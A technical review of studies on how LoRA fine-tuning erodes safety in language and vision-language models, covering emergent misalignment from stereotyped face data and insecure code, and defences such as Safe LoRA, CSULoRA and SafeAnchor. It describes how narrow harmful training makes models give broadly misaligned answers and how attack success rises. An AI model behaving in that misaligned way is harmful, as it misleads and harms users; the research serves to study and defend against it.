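In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first round, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.3 points. Two more rounds, on finance and science, lowered the safety score to 24.9.

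The score averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so refusals may account for only part of the fall. The starting average of 91.4 is also puzzling, because even with perfect refusals and no bias, it requires a score of 74 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. That score seems high for a 7B model from 2023.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety only with some datasets and training settings. A developer who adapts a safety-tuned model to a new task therefore can't predict the outcome and has to measure attack success again.

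### Biased answers about faces

Emergent misalignment goes further than lost refusals, because the model starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) produced it in Gemma3-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question and an answer full of stereotypes. In one example, the question asks whether a teenager is already involved in street crime, and the answer claims gangs recruited him before he was 12.

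The adapters covered all linear layers, including those of the visual encoder, at ranks from 8 to 256. Training took one pass through the data in batches of four, or 375 steps. The researchers then asked the model 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general topics. The model answered each question three times, and a judge model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. Only the worst score for each question counted.

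Before fine-tuning, Gemma3-4B scored 1.37 on the image questions. Afterwards it scored 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. On the text-only questions, the fine-tuned model scored 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128, so testing with text alone would have made the rank-8 model look harmless.

The two tests used different questions, so the image may not explain the whole gap between their results. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment in text-only models spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task, such as giving advice, than to prompts that shared its subject. Gemma3-4B had been trained to answer questions about photographs, which was also the task in the image test, so the shared task may account for part of the gap.

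The scores probably overstate how malicious the model became. Averaging the scores of the three answers instead of keeping the worst lowers the rank-128 score from 70.71 to 55.23. The judge's instructions also say to treat a wrong description of the image as misalignment and to give the higher score when in doubt. One answer that described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture received 95. Training may therefore have caused some of the rise by damaging the model rather than making it malicious. Gulati and Raval compare their results only with the model before training. The dataset includes a safe answer to every question, so training a second model on those answers with the same settings would show how much of the rise comes from damage.

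### Rank or step size?

Gulati and Raval conclude that misalignment grows with LoRA rank. But they set α equal to r and used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank, so the early updates also grew with rank. The rule from Chen, Villar and Hayou would give rank 128 a quarter of the learning rate for rank 8. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of rank from an effect of larger updates. Repeating it with a learning rate tuned for each rank would separate the two.

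Another result appears to contain a mistake. In a separate series of runs, the researchers varied the share of harmful examples in the training data. The run with 10% harmful data scored 39.12 ± 1.51, exactly the score and margin for rank 8 with entirely harmful data. But the 10% run should have used rank 128, because the 100% point in the same series is the rank-128 score. Two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both numbers, and the appendix does not explain the match. The appendix repeats the comparison of ranks with averaged scores and shows the same upward trend, but it includes no similar check of the 10% figure. The claim that a little harmful data causes most of the damage should wait for a correction or a new run.

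### Partial recovery

Gulati and Raval tried two ways to repair the rank-128 model. In the first, they fine-tuned it on about 2,000 safe BeaverTails-V examples on a topic unrelated to the faces. This lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79.

The second method, steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states while the model runs. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states of the misaligned model and the original over a set of prompts, then subtracted it:

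h′ = h − s · average(h_misaligned − h_original)

The strength s sets how much of the average shift to subtract. At s = 1.1, slightly more than the whole shift is subtracted at one layer. The score was then about 55 with either layer 20 or layer 25, so most of the misalignment remained. At s = 1.7, the score fell to 50.36 with layer 20 but rose back to 69.09 with layer 25, probably because the answers became less coherent.

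Askin and colleagues had much more success with text-only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on good answers from a single subject and task usually brought emergent misalignment close to zero, even when the original harmful data came from a different task. This doesn't prove that vision-language models are harder to repair, because the two studies measured misalignment differently. Askin and colleagues counted only answers that were coherent and clearly misaligned, while in the faces study mildly bad or confused answers also raise the average.

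A developer who has kept the LoRA adapter separate from the base model's weights can also remove it, but the model then loses any useful skill it gained from the adapter.

### Insecure code and full fine-tuning

The faces study did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA made the problem worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model. The training data paired 6,000 programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

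After fine-tuning on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, 109 of 3,200 answers were misaligned (3.4%), compared with 11 (0.3%) after full fine-tuning. LoRA training on secure code gave about 0.1%, so the flaws in the code caused the effect. The effect appeared in four of five LoRA runs with different random seeds and in none of the five full fine-tuning runs.

Full fine-tuning sometimes made the model answer in code, which complicates the comparison with LoRA. In one run, 702 of the 800 replies were code, leaving few answers that could express a bad opinion. A lower learning rate produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned. For rank-32 LoRA with the same seed, the share was 6.1%. The gap between the two methods is smaller by this measure, but it remains.

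The kind of harmful data matters more than the fine-tuning method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on openly bad medical advice instead of insecure code, 25.1% of the answers were misaligned after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning.

### Why a higher rank can make things better or worse

After fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment fell as rank rose, from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, the opposite of the trend in the faces study. Drake and Eberstadt also varied the learning rate at both ranks. The table orders the runs by how well they fit the training data and includes one full fine-tuning run for comparison. Misalignment is a percentage of coherent prose answers.

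| Training | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.178 | 1.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7 |

Among the LoRA runs, misalignment rises and then falls as the loss drops. An adapter that has learned almost nothing is harmless, one that has learned the task roughly is the most misaligned, and one that has learned it well is nearly harmless again. Rank seems to matter largely because it affects how much the adapter learns. Full fine-tuning doesn't follow this pattern. It produced about a twelfth as much misalignment as the most misaligned adapter, at almost the same loss. In a separate full fine-tuning run, misaligned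 answers made up no more than 0.75% of all answers at any of the eight points checked during training.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this by saying that the model's hidden states already contain a direction that corresponds to a generally malicious character, and that moving along it makes insecure code somewhat more likely. In their account, a constrained adapter relies on this simpler change, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the coding habit without the malicious character. LoRA's weight changes did concentrate on that direction, at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 for full fine-tuning. But the researchers found no such concentration on a second misalignment direction, which they built without using any of the fine-tuned models.

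Capacity is unlikely to be the constraint. A rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of this model can hold about 16 million bits by Thinking Machines' estimate, and the 6,000 examples need at most about 6 million. The adapter apparently learns the task too slowly or too crudely.

The faces data are more like the bad medical advice than the insecure code, because their answers are openly harmful. An adapter can't fit them without learning to give harmful answers, so one that learns them better should become more harmful. This would reconcile the two trends, but nobody has tested it by training one model on both kinds of data at several ranks.

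The studies show that fine-tuning with LoRA on narrow harmful data can make a model harmful more broadly, and that in one large text-only model LoRA had this effect and full fine-tuning did not. But they don't show that LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning for vision-language models. When fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, and most of the vision-language models in safety research are that small.

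### Repairing a finished adapter

One group of defences edits an adapter after training. To decide what to keep, these methods need an estimate of which weight changes matter for safety. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes it from two released versions of the same model:

V = W_aligned − W_base

W_aligned is a weight matrix from the version with safety training, and W_base is the same matrix from the version before it. The main output directions of V form the safety subspace. If they are the columns of U, a projection in its basic form replaces the adapter's update ΔW with

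ΔW′ = UUᵀΔW

Safe LoRA projects the update onto the safety subspace, which keeps the part of the update that lies in that subspace and deletes the rest. The small adapter from the explanation of LoRA has an update with the rows (0.5, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−0.5, −1, 0). If the safety subspace contains only the first output, the projection keeps the first row and sets the third to zero. Safe LoRA uses a threshold to choose which layers to project.

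SPLoRA uses a distance measure to estimate which adapter layers are most likely to harm safety, then removes the adapter from those layers. This also removes anything useful the adapter learned in them.

CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, shrinks the suspicious parts instead of deleting them. It estimates a safety subspace for a matrix's inputs as well as its outputs, which divides the update into four parts. The part inside both subspaces stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the other three by

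γ = 1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E_part / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total)

E is the sum of the squared entries of a part. The formula balances staying close to the original update against penalising what lies outside the subspaces. For a single entry with original value x₀, the x that minimises (x − x₀)² + λx² is x₀/(1 + λ).

In the small example, suppose the input subspace contains only the first input. The top-left entry, 0.5, lies inside both subspaces, so E_inside is 0.25, while E_total is 2.5. For the entry 1 beside it, λ = 1/0.375, or about 2.67, so the entry shrinks to 0.27. The −0.5 in the third row becomes −0.3, and the −1 becomes −0.27. The result has rank 2, so the method keeps only its strongest singular direction to return the adapter to rank 1. Since λ can't exceed 20, the shrinking step always leaves at least 1/21 of each part.

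### How well the repairs work

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 20,000 examples of following detailed instructions, after replacing 5% of them with harmful requests and answers. They compared CSULoRA with other methods, including AlignGuard-LoRA, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the weights drift in ways that matter for safety. In the table, attack success is the percentage of AdvBench requests answered, and the other score is accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

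| Version | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SPLoRA | 52.3 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 86.8 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5 | 81.8 | 49.2 | 84.4 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA removed nearly all the added risk in both models and kept most of what they had learned. It needs no further training and adds no computation when the model runs. Safe LoRA did almost as well on Gemma but didn't help Llama, which suggests its threshold needs tuning for each model.

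The comparison somewhat favours CSULoRA. The researchers ran the other methods with default or recommended settings, trained with a single random seed, and used phrase matching to detect refusals. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Both repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals, so they may refuse more harmless requests that look risky.

### Does the safety subspace contain safety?

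Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both rely on the assumption that the difference between a model's aligned and base versions mostly reflects safety. But alignment training also teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the subspace derived from this difference a proxy that may be noisy or mixed with other things.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements give a reason to doubt the repair methods. They computed the corresponding difference in hidden states between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on secure code moved the model back towards the base version as much as fine-tuning on insecure code did, and the misalignment direction was nearly perpendicular to this difference. Hidden states are not weights, so this doesn't refute the repair methods, but it shows that moving away from the aligned version can be different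 from becoming misaligned.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, object to using a single fixed subspace. They trained pairs of adapters for eight professional fields, one with safety data mixed in and one without. The change needed to turn the unsafe adapter into the safe one had almost unrelated directions in different fields. They instead train a network on such pairs to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones. It cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and preserved 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. The user needs no safety data, but someone first has to train a converter for each base model.

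Their adapters ran on base models that had never learned to refuse, so the correction had to supply all of the refusal behavior. CSULoRA's task is easier because the aligned weights remain beneath the adapter. The near-perpendicular corrections may therefore be weaker evidence about CSULoRA's usual setting.

### Protecting safety during training

SafeAnchor, from Guo and colleagues, is for models that go through one fine-tuning after another. It starts with 500 examples of refusals and harmless answers and computes how the probability of each answer depends on the adapter's parameters. The directions with the strongest effect, about eight per layer, become the protected ones. During training on a new field, the method subtracts the protected part from each gradient g:

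g′ = g − VVᵀg

The columns of V are the protected directions. If the only protected direction is (1, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), training uses (0, 4). In layers where safety matters less, the method restores some of the removed part. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions on the safety examples. After training on each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it briefly on safety data if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

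After fine-tuning on medicine, law and programming, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.2 for safety with SafeAnchor and 43.6 with plain LoRA. Its average score in the three fields was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with plain LoRA. Mixing 10% safety data into each training set, a much simpler precaution, gave 64.8 for safety and 60.9 for the three fields. Safe LoRA gave 61.3 for safety and 57.8 for the fields. SafeAnchor made each training step about 18% slower and needed about 12 minutes per field to find the directions it protects.

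Most of the safety benefit came from the gradient projection, since the safety score was still 82.4 without the extra penalty and the retraining. Updating the directions after each field also helped, and the score fell to 80.1 without it. One likely reason is that A usually has no gradient at the start of LoRA training, so directions found at that point can protect only B.

A less demanding precaution is to reframe the training data. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to the insecure-code examples presenting them as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. Misaligned answers fell from about 5% to zero in all three LoRA runs. The model also wrote insecure code less often afterwards, so the note weakened the coding habit itself as well as its spread to misaligned answers.

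Blocking a harmful direction during fine-tuning can make a model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then removed the push before testing. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4% on average, while pushing in a random direction lowered them to 12.0%. The researchers think training compensated for the push by moving the model further along the misalignment direction. SafeAnchor instead protects directions that support refusals, but its tests used ordinary data from three to five fields and no openly harmful answers.

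### Do the defences carry over to images?

Gemma-3-4B, one of the two models in the CSULoRA comparison, is the vision-language model from the faces study, but the CSULoRA training and tests used only text. SafeAnchor's results come from two text-only models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. None of these experiments shows whether a repaired adapter would still refuse a harmful request that comes with a picture, and the faces study shows how different text and image results can be.

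The safety subspace is also harder to define for a model like LLaVA. The difference between its language part and the base language model includes what it learned about images, and vision training may already have weakened the refusals that the subspace should capture. Comparing the model just before and after safety fine-tuning would give a cleaner estimate. If that fine-tuning used LoRA, the difference is the safety adapter's update.

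Developers can also inspect an adapter before using it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier using only the singular values and directions of the weights separated healthy adapters from altered ones without error, on a test set of only 11. It failed completely on adapters made by a different method. When trained on DPO adapters, it rated every adapter built from steering directions as healthier than every altered DPO adapter, even though the steered adapters left the model unable to write coherent text.
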